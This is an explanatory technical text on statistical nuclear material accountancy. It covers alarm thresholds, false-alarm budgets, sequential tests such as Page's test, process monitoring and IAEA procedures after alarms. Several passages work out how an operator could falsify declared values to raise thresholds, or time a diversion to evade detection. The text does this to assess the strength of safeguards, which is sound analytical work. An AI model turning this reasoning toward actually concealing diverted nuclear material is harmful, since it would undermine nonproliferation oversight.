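Sampling works best in a store, where all the cans are available at once. Material that flows through a plant is harder to check because one batch may have entered the process before the next arrives, so the inspector has to decide batch by batch whether to measure. Avenhaus and colleagues assumed in the calculations for the Hanau plant that the inspector only supervised the operator's measurements of receipts and shipments and did not repeat them.

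In *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring*, Jarman and Smith (2016) examined a proposal to measure all the declared flows with the inspectorate's own instruments, running without an inspector present. If such systems prove viable, they could provide "a true inspector's estimate of MUF", because the inspectorate would no longer have to extrapolate from a sample of the flows. Jarman and Smith compared the detection probabilities of unattended monitoring and conventional sampling over time for simple losses, and showed how to combine the two.

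Measuring every batch would remove the sampling error but not the systematic error. Suppose unattended instruments at the 1,000 kg plant measured every receipt and shipment with a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.5%, while the inventory errors stayed the same. If the systematic errors for receipts and shipments were independent, the standard deviation of the inspector's balance would be 7.5 kg. At an α of 5%, the inspector would detect a loss of 8 kg only 28% of the time, compared with 70% with the operator's more accurate measurements. If the same systematic error applied to both flows and cancelled, the standard deviation would fall to 2.5 kg and the inspector would detect the loss 94% of the time.

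These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the proposal would work best where material enters and leaves in a similar form. Enrichment plants fit this description better than reprocessing plants, since uranium usually enters and leaves them as the same compound. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues argued in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* that inspectors at enrichment plants needed better radiation measurements to verify declared production. They noted that inspectors still relied on instruments that someone had to operate during an inspection.

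The operator has access to any monitoring instrument left in its plant, so the IAEA requires unattended systems to reveal tampering and to authenticate and encrypt their data. Even a secure system would measure only the flows. Inspectors would still have to verify the stock inside the plant, including the hold-up in its pipes, before they could close the balance.

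## Why the actual false-alarm rate can exceed the stated one

Every alarm threshold is a multiple of a standard deviation that the evaluator can only estimate. The IAEA glossary notes that evaluators traditionally treat the estimated σMUF as the true one and assume that MUF follows a normal distribution. If the estimate is too low, the threshold is too low as well, and false alarms will be more frequent than the stated α.

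At the example plant, σMUF is estimated at 3.7 kg, so an α of 5% gives a threshold of 6.1 kg. Most of this uncertainty comes from a systematic error of 0.3% in the input measurement. If that error is really 0.5%, σMUF is 5.5 kg and the false-alarm probability is 13%. With a threshold of three estimated standard deviations, or 11.1 kg, the false-alarm probability is 2.1% instead of 0.13%. The higher threshold still gives fewer false alarms, but they are 15 times as frequent as stated, compared with 2.6 times at the lower threshold.

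Overestimating the systematic error makes losses harder to detect. If the true systematic error is 0.15%, σMUF is 2.65 kg. The 6.1 kg threshold then detects a loss of 8 kg 76% of the time, while a threshold based on the true σMUF would detect it 92% of the time.

The false-alarm probability also depends on the shape of the error distribution, mostly at high thresholds. Suppose the errors have the standard deviation that the evaluator expects but follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. A threshold of 1.645σ then gives a false-alarm probability of 4.4%, slightly below the stated 5%, but 3σ gives 0.59%, more than four times the stated 0.13%. The usual argument for assuming a normal distribution is that a balance combines many errors. This argument is weaker at the example plant, where one systematic error contributes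 65% of the variance.

Even with a correct σMUF, α is an average over all the values the systematic errors might take. If the same faulty reference material makes the laboratory's input measurement always read 0.6% too high for years, about 48% of the plant's annual balances will set off a false alarm. If the measurement always reads 0.6% too low, false alarms almost disappear, but the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss falls to 3%.

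### What three past inspections can establish

Evaluators estimate measurement errors largely from past inspections, and a given plant and method may have had only a few. *Setting Alarm Thresholds in Measurements with Systematic and Random Errors* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues, 2019) simulates how this affects tests that compare the operator's and the inspector's values item by item. In the main example, inspectors have measured 10 items in each of three past inspections. The random and systematic errors are equally large and normally distributed, and the systematic error changes between inspections.

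The evaluator estimates the total standard deviation from the 30 differences and sets the threshold at 1.65 times the estimate. If the estimate were exact, the false-alarm probability would be 5%. In the simulation, the actual probability was 5% or less in only 38% of cases.

The 30 differences contain only three systematic errors. The scatter within each inspection gives a good estimate of the random error, but the evaluator must estimate the systematic error from just three averages, one per inspection. The averages often lie close together by chance, which makes the systematic error look smaller than it is. Occasionally they lie far apart, and the estimate is much too high. The estimated variance is therefore correct on average but too low most of the time. Even with 1,000 items measured in each of the three inspections, the figure would still be about 37%.

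The 38% exaggerates the problem, because even after 100 inspections the estimate would be too low about half the time, though usually by very little. The size of the excess matters more. Under the simulation's assumptions, the median false-alarm probability is about 6.5%, and about one set of past inspections in twenty gives more than 14%. For a threshold of three estimated standard deviations, the figures are 0.3% and 2.6%, compared with a stated 0.13%.

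Poor estimates also affect how many items inspectors plan to measure. In a simulation by Burr, inspectors had to measure 22 items for the D statistic to detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability. When the evaluator had two pairs of measurements from each of two past inspections, the calculated number was typically wrong by about 13. With 100 pairs from each of five inspections, it was still typically wrong by about six.

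### Tolerance intervals

The evaluator can allow for a poor estimate by using a tolerance interval, a range that, with a stated confidence, contains at least a given share of all future values. This differs from the more familiar confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed quantity such as the true average.

Suppose an evaluator has 10 independent past differences, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is 2.26 × 1%/√10, or about 0.7%, either way. It would be a very bad alarm threshold, because many individual differences between correct measurements lie outside it. The evaluator needs an upper tolerance bound, a value that at least 95% of future differences will stay below, with 99% confidence. For normally distributed differences, the bound is the average plus k standard deviations, where

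k = t′/√n

and t′ is the 99th percentile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√n. This distribution allows for errors in both the estimated average and the estimated standard deviation.

| Past differences | 95% confidence interval for the average | Upper tolerance bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.72% | 3.74% |
| 20 | ±0.47% | 2.81% |
| 30 | ±0.37% | 2.52% |
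| Unlimited | ±0% | 1.645% |

With more data, the confidence interval shrinks to a point, but the tolerance bound only falls to the threshold for a known standard deviation.

Real inspection data come in groups that share a systematic error, so this formula does not apply directly. Burr, Bonner and colleagues instead simulated many sets of three inspections and looked for the multiplier that kept the actual false-alarm probability at or below 5% in 99% of them. It was 2.52 when the systematic variance was a quarter of the random variance, 2.94 when they were equal and 4.23 when the systematic variance was four times as large. (The paper gives these as ratios of standard deviations, but the multipliers fit its other results only if they are ratios of variances.)

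The evaluator does not know this ratio either. For one simulated data set with a true ratio of 1, the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.036 to 176. Allowing for this uncertainty raised the multiplier to 11.2 for a test in both directions. A Bayesian calculation brought it down to 5.2, but much of that reduction came from assuming in advance that the instruments did not have a very large ratio.

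The evaluator can avoid assuming any distribution by using the smallest and largest past differences as the limits. The probability that n independent differences enclose at least 95% of future ones is

1 − n × 0.95^(n−1) + (n − 1) × 0.95^n

This reaches 95% with 93 differences and 99% with 130. Each difference has to come from a separate inspection, because items measured in the same inspection share a systematic error. At one inspection a year, the evaluator would need 130 years of data to reach 99%.

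### The price in missed diversions

A higher multiplier lets more real shortfalls go undetected. In the store of 2 kg cans, the neutron counter had a random error of 20 grams and a systematic error of 10 grams, so the systematic variance was a quarter of the random variance. With that ratio and 10 cans measured in each of three past inspections, the multiplier is 2.52. The table shows the chance of detecting a shortfall of 60 grams in a measured can if the estimated standard deviation is correct.

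| Multiplier | Threshold | False-alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 37 g | 5% | 85% |
| 2.52 | 56 g | 0.6% | 56% |
| 3 | 67 g | 0.13% | 38% |

The evaluator gives up 29 percentage points of detection probability to guard against a bad estimate. If the estimate is good, the false-alarm probability is far below the 5% the evaluator was willing to accept. More past inspections reduce this loss because they bring the multiplier closer to 1.645.

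*Setting Alarm Thresholds in Measurements with Systematic and Random Errors* concludes that the common threshold of three standard deviations keeps false alarms acceptably rare when there is a modest amount of past data. A multiplier of 3 is above the 2.52 and 2.94 from the simulation, though below the 4.23 for a large systematic error. It is therefore a reasonable way to keep the false-alarm probability below 5%, but the evaluator should not rely on its nominal 0.13%.

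### Errors missing from the calculation

A tolerance interval accounts for limited data, but it cannot correct for a source of error that affects future measurements and is missing from the data or the model. Metrologists call such errors "dark uncertainty". They show up when field measurements scatter more than the known sources of error can explain.

Gamma-ray measurements of uranium enrichment, for example, have errors of 2 to 4% for drums of uranium oxide, although the calculated error is 1% or less. Burr and colleagues report even larger errors for some other items, especially at low enrichment. If an evaluator assumes a standard deviation of 1% and sets the threshold at 3%, the stated false-alarm probability is 0.13%. The actual probability is 6.7% if the true standard deviation is 2%, and 23% if it is 4%.

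Repeating the measurement on one drum would not reveal the problem. If the drum's wall is thicker than the evaluator assumed, every reading is too low by a similar amount, so the readings agree. The error becomes visible only when someone also measures many drums with a more accurate method and compares the results.

Such a comparison also needs a lot of data. Burr and colleagues simulated a case with no hidden error, in which the known sources predicted a standard deviation of about 11% for the difference between operator and inspector. Three inspections with 10 pairs each gave an estimate of 12%, with a 95% range of 7 to 21%. If the range kept the same relative width, the estimate would have to reach about 19% before the range excluded the predicted 11%, so a substantial hidden error could go unnoticed for years.

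### Updating the estimates

The IAEA calls its estimates from past inspections "performance values". It derives them separately for each facility, material type and measurement method, often by combining the paired results of many inspections. According to Bonner and colleagues, these inspections last about a week and happen once or a few times a year, so an estimate typically draws on several years of data.

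Grubbs's method relies on the covariance of the operator's and the inspector's results, and it can give absurd estimates when samples are small. Burr shows real data from three inspections, with four uranium oxide drums measured in each. In two of the three, the inspector's results tended to fall as the operator's rose, which implies a negative variance for the true contents, an impossible value. Larger samples help, but in simulations by Bonner and colleagues with 10 pairs from each of five inspections, the estimated systematic error still had an uncertainty of about 50%.

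They also tested how such uncertainty affects a year of monthly balances. When they let the random errors vary by 30% and the systematic errors by 50%, the chance that a test of cumulative MUF would detect a certain four-month loss ranged from 11% to 92%, compared with 50% when the errors were known exactly. Some other tests were much less affected by the uncertainty and detected the same loss at least 96% of the time.

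An evaluator can improve the estimates by combining the inspection data with prior knowledge. The evaluator starts with a range of plausible error sizes, perhaps based on the physics of the instrument, simulates inspections for many values in that range, and keeps only the values that produce data similar to the real inspections. These values form an updated range, which the evaluator can narrow after each new inspection. In tests by Bonner and colleagues, ranges that should have contained the true error 95% of the time did so even for several non-normal distributions. When the true errors came from a range 1.3 times as wide as the evaluator had assumed, the figure fell to about 90%.

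The IAEA warns that discarding unusually large differences without a clear explanation can make measurements look less variable than they are. This lowers the next threshold and causes more false alarms. But if one of those differences came from a diversion, keeping it in the data raises the threshold and makes the next diversion easier to hide.

### The operator's half of the data

The operator being tested supplies one of the two values in every pair. Grubbs's method assumes that the operator reports these values honestly, but the thresholds evaluators use to detect falsification depend on earlier data from the same operator. Undetected falsification in that data can therefore affect later tests.

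Suppose the operator of the store adds random changes with a standard deviation of 2% to its declared values for several years. The estimated standard deviation of the differences rises from about 1.1% to 2.3%, and the three-sigma threshold for a 2 kg can rises from 67 to 137 grams. The operator then stops adding noise and takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, or 8 kg in total. If an inspector measures one of these cans, the chance of an alarm is now 5%, compared with 93% under the original threshold. The D statistic is harder to manipulate because averaging removes most of the added noise. To weaken that test too, the operator would have to shift all its declared values up in some inspections and down in others.

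Inspectors have some protection against this. Their own readings do not become noisier, so with enough data the evaluator can attribute the extra variation to the operator. A sudden 2% variation in an operator's plutonium analyses would also far exceed the IAEA target value, which is 0.15% for random error in the titration of plutonium oxide. The evaluator could cap the error estimate used to set thresholds at the target value. But an honest plant with poor equipment would then have a false-alarm rate above the stated α, so the evaluator would first have to find out why the plant's measurements were worse.

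## How repeated testing uses up the false-alarm allowance

If a plant closes its material balance once a year, plutonium removed just after a physical inventory will not show up as missing for almost a year, but turning it into weapon components may take only weeks. Near-real-time accountancy shortens this delay by closing a balance every few days or weeks. Large reprocessing plants typically close one every 10 to 30 days (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015, *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*).

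Operators cannot empty the plant that often, so they estimate the contents of tanks and columns while the process runs. At the THORP reprocessing plant in England, staff measured plutonium concentrations too rarely to close a full balance every week. Between full balances they closed approximate ones about once a day, inferring the concentration from the liquid's density.

A shorter balance period covers less material, so σMUF is smaller and a sudden loss is easier to detect. But each balance is another opportunity for a false alarm. The evaluator therefore has to decide what chance of a false alarm to accept over a year and divide that allowance among the tests.

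### Twelve tests instead of one

Suppose an evaluator tests twelve monthly balances at an α of 5% each, and their errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, so a plant where nothing is missing would face an investigation almost every other year. To hold the yearly figure at 5%, the evaluator has to reduce α for each test to

1 − 0.95^(1/12) = 0.43%

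This raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.63 standard deviations of the monthly balance.

The effect on detection depends on how quickly the diverter works. One annual test has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.29σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the annual balance. If monthly errors are independent, each monthly balance has a standard deviation of σ/√12, or 0.29σ. If the diverter takes everything in one month, the loss is 11.4 monthly standard deviations and that month's test is almost certain to detect it. If the diverter spreads the loss evenly over the year, each month's share is only 0.95 standard deviations. Each test then has a 4.6% chance of raising an alarm, and the chance of at least one alarm in twelve tests is about 43%.

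Published detection probabilities can look better than they are if α applies to each balance instead of each year. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing*, studied a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. In its chemical separation area, a single balance with an α of 5% would detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with these probabilities:

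| Length of the balance period | Detection of 8 kg lost within the period |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% |
| 30 days | 82% |
| 180 days | 25% |
| 360 days | 20% |

Weekly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, would cause at least one false alarm in 93% of years. If the false-alarm probability were limited to 5% for the whole year and the balances were independent, weekly tests would detect the 8 kg about 67% of the time and monthly tests about 47%. Both figures are still well above the 20% for an annual balance.

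### Why extra balances cannot improve the guarantee

Testing the twelve figures separately is a crude way to look for a slow loss, because it misses the pattern of many small positive results. A better rule would use all twelve together. In 1981 Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech proved a limit on what any such rule can achieve. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) sets out the result.

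The evaluator chooses a test with a fixed yearly α. A diverter who knows the test and wants a certain total then chooses how much to take each month. If the evaluator knew this pattern, the Neyman–Pearson method would give the best test, which uses a weighted sum of the monthly MUFs. Since the evaluator does not know it, the diverter can choose the pattern that even the best test detects least often. The diverter does this by taking more in the months whose errors contribute most to the uncertainty of the annual balance, or equal amounts if the errors are equal and independent.

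The best test against that pattern gives every month the same weight. It adds up the twelve MUFs, and the intermediate inventories cancel, leaving the annual balance. How the diverter spreads a given total loss over the year does not affect this balance, so no test can guarantee a higher detection probability than a single test of the annual balance.

This result assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with known variances and correlations, that the operator's figures are true, and that the number of periods and the total loss are fixed. It also counts a loss as detected even if the alarm comes at the end of the year, which conflicts with the aim of timely detection. A test that uses the monthly figures can raise an alarm sooner and be much better at detecting most patterns of loss, but it will be worse at detecting the slowest one.

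The guarantee also applies only to losses within a single year. Burr, Hamada and colleagues consider a diverter who takes 3.3σ evenly between July of one year and June of the next. Each annual balance then contains half the loss and has a 50% chance of detecting it. The chance of detection in at least one of the two years is therefore 75%, compared with 95% if the whole loss fell within one year.

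### Why successive balances are correlated

The calculation for twelve tests assumed independent errors, but consecutive balances share a measurement. January's closing inventory is also February's opening inventory. If the staff measure it 1 kg too low, January's MUF is 1 kg too high and February's is 1 kg too low.

Suppose each inventory has an error of 1 kg, and a month's receipts and shipments together have an error of 0.5 kg. The variance of a monthly MUF is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25 kg², so its standard deviation is 1.5 kg. Two successive MUFs share one inventory with opposite signs, so their covariance is −1 kg² and their correlation is −1/2.25 = −0.44.

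Over a year the intermediate inventories cancel, so the annual balance has a variance of 1 + 1 + 12 × 0.25 = 5 kg² and a standard deviation of 2.2 kg. An annual test detects a loss of 7.4 kg 95% of the time. Twelve monthly tests would detect the same loss only about 15% of the time if the diverter spread it evenly, compared with 43% when the monthly errors were independent. If the diverter took it all in one month, the monthly tests would still detect it 99% of the time.

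Persistent systematic errors have the opposite effect, because an instrument that is not recalibrated pushes successive MUFs in the same direction. Avenhaus and colleagues used a model plant that separates 10,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes a balance every five working days. The standard deviation of one balance is 4.0 kg. If the errors were independent, the sum of sixty balances would have a standard deviation of 31 kg. With no recalibration for 300 working days, as the study assumes, it is 154 kg. With recalibration after every balance and no systematic error in the inventories, it would be 21 kg.

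Correlation between balances also changes the yearly false-alarm probability. Dividing the allowance equally among the tests keeps the total within the allowance whatever the correlation, as it does for separate tests of MUF and D, so twelve tests at 0.42% each keep the yearly probability at or below 5%. If the balances are strongly correlated, the resulting thresholds are stricter than necessary, and evaluators usually find better ones by simulating many years in which no loss occurs.

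### Adding up the balances

The simplest sequential test uses the cumulative sum of MUF (CUMUF). After each balance, the evaluator adds the new MUF to the previous total and compares the sum with a threshold for that period. The intermediate inventories cancel, so CUMUF is the balance from the start of the year to the latest inventory. It also estimates how much material is missing, which helps the evaluator after an alarm.

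Successive values of CUMUF share most of their errors, so a false alarm in one period is often followed by another in the next. Each test can therefore have a higher α than an equal division of the allowance would give. In an example by Avenhaus and colleagues with two balances, the correlation between the first MUF and the sum of both is 0.75, and each test can have an α of 3.2% instead of half of 5%, or 2.5%. A single test at the end would detect a loss of 19.9 kg 95% of the time. The two CUMUF tests offer a chance of an earlier alarm and detect the loss only slightly less often, 94% of the time if it is split equally between the periods and 93% if it all occurs in the second.

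CUMUF's weakness is that it also accumulates errors. By the sixtieth balance at the model plant, its standard deviation is 154 kg, compared with 4 kg for the latest balance alone, so a sudden loss is harder to detect.

### Turning MUF into independent residuals

An evaluator can remove the correlation by predicting each MUF from the earlier ones and testing only the residual, which is the actual MUF minus the predicted one. Dividing the residual by its standard deviation gives the standardised independently transformed MUF (SITMUF).

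In the example with a 1 kg inventory error, suppose January's MUF is 1.8 kg. Part of that probably comes from an inventory reading that was too low, which would make February's MUF too low. The predicted value for February is the covariance divided by the variance, times January's MUF:

−1/2.25 × 1.8 = −0.8 kg

If the observed MUF for February is 0.4 kg, the residual is 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2 kg, so a result that looked harmless is now somewhat more suspicious. The variance of the residual is 2.25 − 1²/2.25 = 1.81 kg², so its standard deviation is 1.34 kg and SITMUF is 1.2/1.34 = 0.89.

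K. B. Stewart arrived at the same calculation in 1958 by asking whether the book inventory or the measured inventory should open the new period. The most accurate choice is a weighted average of the two that gives more weight to the figure with the smaller variance. Here, the average is 44% book value and 56% measured value, and a February balance that starts from it has the same 1.2 kg residual.

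Each month the evaluator has more earlier results to use, so in this example the standard deviation of the residual falls from 1.5 kg in January to 1.34 kg in February and eventually to 1.28 kg. This makes a late loss easier to detect, which is partly why Burr and colleagues recommend the transformation. The transformation also simplifies the thresholds, which then depend only on the number of balances and not on how a particular plant's errors are correlated. The evaluator still has to know those correlations to calculate the residuals.

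### Page's test

E. S. Page published a test in 1954 for detecting a change in an industrial process. In nuclear accountancy, the evaluator usually applies it to SITMUF. After each balance, the evaluator calculates

P = max(0, previous P + x − k)

and raises an alarm if P exceeds h. Here x is the new residual in standard deviations, and k is an amount subtracted each time. When nothing is missing, x averages zero, so the subtraction keeps pulling P back to zero. When material disappears regularly and x averages more than k, P climbs.

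The best k is half the shift the evaluator most wants to detect, so a k of 0.5 suits a loss that raises each residual by one standard deviation. The evaluator then simulates many years without a loss and increases h until only 5% of them contain an alarm.

If P carries over from one year to the next, a false alarm is eventually certain, so the evaluator sets the average time between false alarms instead. An average of 20 years corresponds to a yearly false-alarm probability of about 5%. For monthly balances and k = 0.5, this requires h to be about 3.7. The table shows the test applied to an invented series.

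| Month | Residual x | Previous P + x − 0.5 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| February | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| March | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| April | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| May | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| June | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| July | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| August | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| September | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| October | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 (alarm) |

No single residual reaches the monthly threshold of 2.63, but the run of positive values sets off the alarm in October, two months before the annual balance. P was last at zero in April, which suggests the loss began in May.

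Another test, GEMUF, is designed to approximate the Neyman–Pearson test when the loss pattern is unknown. The Neyman–Pearson test weights the MUFs by the loss in each period, and GEMUF uses the observed MUFs as estimates of those losses (the "GE" is from *geschätzt*, German for "estimated"). This amounts to summing the squares of the SITMUF values. For the ten months in the table, the sum is 12.5, well below 18.3, the value it would exceed 5% of the time if there were no loss.

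Squaring makes GEMUF sensitive to one large residual, whenever it occurs, but discards the sign, so a run of small positive values counts no more than the same values with alternating signs. If the 3.29σ loss is spread evenly over twelve independent months, a single GEMUF test at the end of the year has about a 54% chance of detecting it, compared with 95% for a test of the annual balance.

### How the tests perform in simulations

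Burr, Hamada and colleagues compared an annual test with a version of Page's test that averaged about 20 years between false alarms. Losses are given in multiples of σ, the standard deviation of the annual balance.

| Loss | Annual test | Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3σ, spread evenly from July to June | 75% | 79% |
| 3.3σ, in one balance period | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65σ, in one balance period | 50% | 96% |

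Page's test does best when the diverter works quickly. In the first row, it beats the annual test only slightly, and only because the loss falls partly in one year and partly in the next.

The model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues gives more extreme results because its systematic errors persist. The table shows the chance of an alarm within sixty balances for tests that each have an overall false-alarm probability of 5%. The figures for a single final test follow from its standard deviation of 154 kg.

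| Loss | One final test | CUMUF | Page's test on MUF | Page's test on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, almost evenly over all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 kg, evenly over periods 11 to 50 | 9% | 7% | 9% | 96% |
| 50 kg, in two blocks of six periods | 9% | 7% | 9% | over 99% |
| 500 kg, almost evenly over all 60 periods | 94% | 90% | 94% | 26% |

Starting the theft ten periods late and stopping ten periods early raises the chance of detection from 5% to 96%. An input instrument that always reads slightly too high adds the same amount to every MUF, as does a steady theft, so the evaluator cannot use the residuals to distinguish them. But if the theft begins in period 11, the evaluator already has ten balances that show the constant error and can see the change.

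The 96% is fragile because it assumes that the systematic errors stay exactly the same for 300 working days and that the evaluator knows every variance and correlation. A recalibration could produce a change similar to the one a theft would cause. Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well the residual tests would perform if these assumptions were wrong. Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, later included uncertainty in the estimated correlations when they compared annual and frequent tests.

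The speed of detection is more encouraging. When the 50 kg loss occurred in two blocks and the first began in period 20, Page's test on the residuals raised its first alarm in period 23 on average, about three weeks after the theft began. By then, the diverter would have taken roughly 15 kg, almost two significant quantities.

Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985), in *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, simulated reprocessing plants of several sizes with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%. Under some operating conditions, near-real-time accountancy reduced both the detectable amount and the detection time by a factor of 10 to 20 compared with annual inventories. These reductions are compatible with the proof by Avenhaus and Jaech because they apply to particular diversion patterns, while the proof concerns the pattern that is hardest to detect.

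### Combining tests for abrupt and protracted losses

A single Page's test cannot detect fast and slow losses equally well. With a k of 0.5, a loss that raises the residuals by only 0.3 standard deviations does not make P climb steadily, because the k subtracted at each step exceeds the average increase. A smaller k lets such a loss accumulate, but chance errors accumulate too, so h has to be larger.

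A sudden loss calls for the opposite settings. If P is at zero and one residual is 3.5, P rises only to 3.0 in the test in the table, which raises no alarm. With a k of 2 and an h of 1, P rises to 1.5 and the test raises an alarm. Burr and colleagues therefore suggest running two Page's tests together, one with a large k and small h for abrupt losses and one with a small k and large h for protracted ones.

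The two tests must share the yearly allowance, but the shares need not be equal. Suppose the evaluator at the plant with independent monthly errors gives 4% to an annual test and 1% to the twelve monthly tests together. The annual test then detects a loss of 3.29σ 94% of the time, and the monthly tests detect a loss of 1.38σ in a single month 95% of the time. With the whole 5%, the monthly tests would detect a single-month loss of 1.23σ equally often. The evaluator therefore gets most of the benefit of frequent balances while lowering the probability of detecting a slow loss by only one percentage point.

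Burr, Hamada and colleagues tried a similar combination of an annual test and a continuing Page's test, again with a total allowance of 5% a year. It detected the 3.3σ loss from July to June 88% of the time. It is unclear whether this is better than Page's test alone, because the paper gives that test's detection probability as 79% in one place and 89% in another.

Adding more tests eventually becomes counterproductive. Avenhaus and colleagues rejected proposals to use all the available procedures at once because doing so would make the false-alarm probability uncontrollable. They recommended two tests, one based on the cumulative sum of MUF and one on the residuals.

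### Process monitoring

Process monitoring uses data that plant operators already collect, and they collect it much more often than they close balances. Instruments in a reprocessing plant record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank every few seconds.

Burr, Hamada and colleagues divide each tank's record into waiting periods and transfers. A tank's volume should not change during a waiting period, and the amount that leaves one tank during a transfer should match the amount that arrives in the next. The difference between the measured and predicted values is a residual, which the evaluator can test in the same way as MUF. A loss from a waiting tank is especially easy to detect because the same instrument measures the level before and after, so its systematic error cancels.

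However, these instruments measure the liquid, and the amount of plutonium in it is only inferred. A diverter could remove some of the solution and replace it with the same volume of another liquid of the same density. The level and density readings would then look normal. In a plant that handles about 50 kg of plutonium a day, concentrations downstream might also return to normal before the next monthly balance.

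Burr, Hamada and colleagues simulated a plant with 13 vessels, which gave 14 daily series including the overall balance. Testing each series every day for a year would mean 5,110 tests. If the tests were independent, each would need a threshold of 4.26 standard deviations to keep the yearly false-alarm probability at 5%. That is only about 60% higher than the threshold for twelve tests, although there are more than 400 times as many tests.

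A higher threshold can be worth accepting if the new measurements are much more precise. In the simulation, the standard deviation of the daily balance was 0.70 units, mostly because of the large stock in the vessels, while that of the input residual was only 0.04. A loss of 0.4 units at the input would therefore be ten standard deviations in the input residual but only about half a standard deviation in the balance.

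The study ran Page's test on all 14 series and combined the results, rather than setting a separate threshold for each. It used either the largest of the 14 values or their average, together with a second test that continued across balance periods. It set the thresholds by simulation so that the whole system had a false-alarm probability of 5% a year. The largest value was better at detecting a loss from one vessel, and the average was better when the loss was spread over all of them. For a slow loss spread across the plant, the ordinary balance could still be better than either.

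The simulation used assumed measurement errors, and real plants also produce innocent discrepancies. For example, if a flow changes between two recorded times, the volumes can appear to disagree by 1 or 2%. In 2015, inspectors had no agreed way to authenticate the operator's process data, so a state could have falsified the readings.

Surveillance sensors also need a false-alarm allowance. Hakkila and colleagues designed systems to watch the openings in two areas of the Barnwell plant, with expected false-alarm rates of 0.019 and 0.010 per day, or about seven and four a year respectively.

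### Machine learning and the alarm budget

A machine-learning detector can learn what normal plant data look like and score how unusual each new set of readings is. The evaluator still has to choose the score that counts as an alarm. If the detector sees only the series of MUFs, and the conditions of the proof by Avenhaus and Jaech hold, training cannot give it a better guarantee than the annual balance provides. Its potential advantage is in combining many kinds of process data whose relationships are hard to describe with equations.

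Any detector finds more losses if it is allowed more false alarms, so a comparison is fair only when all detectors have the same allowance. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compares detectors at a fixed allowance on a simulator and a real plant. For accountancy, the allowance should cover a whole year. A false-positive rate of 1% per day would produce at least one false alarm in 97% of years if the days were independent.

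The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) covers detectors used to search for lost or stolen radioactive material, and gives one false alarm per eight hours as an example of a suitable limit. That is about 1,100 a year, or 22,000 times the rate of a test with one false alarm in 20 years. Such a limit may be tolerable for a search team that can check an alarm on the spot, but not for an inspectorate that has to question a government. The paper also cites research showing that even sophisticated models drift from their best performance over time, so a threshold that gave the intended false-alarm rate at installation may need adjusting later.

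*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes a method for checking whether someone has manipulated a radiation detector used in arms control. In its demonstration, the method raises an alarm if any one of many comparisons exceeds a fixed threshold. According to the paper, false positives become more likely as the number of measurements grows, and a future version should correct for this. The paper also discusses machine learning as an alternative, but says a simpler statistic may be easier to negotiate into a treaty.

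A simple statistic also makes the false-alarm rate easier to check. For Page's test on independent normal residuals, anyone can calculate the rate from k and h. For a trained detector, evaluators have to run the detector on data without a diversion and count the alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly false-alarm probability is below 5%, they would need 59 years of operation without an alarm. No plant can supply that much data under unchanged conditions, so the evaluators would have to rely on simulated years, and the accuracy of the measured rate would depend on how realistic the simulator is.

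## What has happened after alarms at real plants

A MUF of 12 kg of plutonium in the example plant's annual balance would exceed even the three-sigma threshold of 11.1 kg. The alarm would only start an inquiry, and since diversion is rare, investigators would probably find an innocent cause.

### From an alarm to the Board of Governors

Evaluators start with the records, which are the easiest thing to check, and compare the plant's ledger with the state's reports to look for clerical mistakes. If they find one, the state submits a correction and the evaluators recalculate MUF.

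If the records are right, the operator can recheck calibrations, reanalyse any samples the laboratory has kept and reweigh containers, though not a batch that the plant has since dissolved. The operator may also have to look for hold-up, first with detectors outside the equipment and then by shutting down the process, flushing the pipes and taking equipment apart. According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors may use routine inspections to verify information on the possible causes of MUF. If an item they measure appears to be falsified, they can draw a further sample.

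The Agency classifies what remains by size. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors find. If it involves at least one significant quantity, it counts as a possible anomaly, meaning that it might result from diversion and the Agency has to resolve it. The 12 kg would be a possible anomaly. At the example plant, with an α of 5% and a threshold of 6.1 kg, about seven in ten false alarms would be below 8 kg and remain discrepancies. At the large reprocessing plant, where the threshold is 132 kg, every false alarm would count as a possible anomaly.

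If the plant cannot explain the difference, the Agency asks the state to explain it. The state must submit a special report if it loses more material than its agreement specifies. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the Agency can seek a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspectors cannot enter. The Agency must consult the state first and needs its agreement for the extra access. If action by the state is essential and urgent, the Agency's Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member states, can call on the state to act without delay.

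The Board can also report the state to the United Nations Security Council. Under INFCIRC/153, it can do so if the Agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, even without finding that the state diverted anything. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

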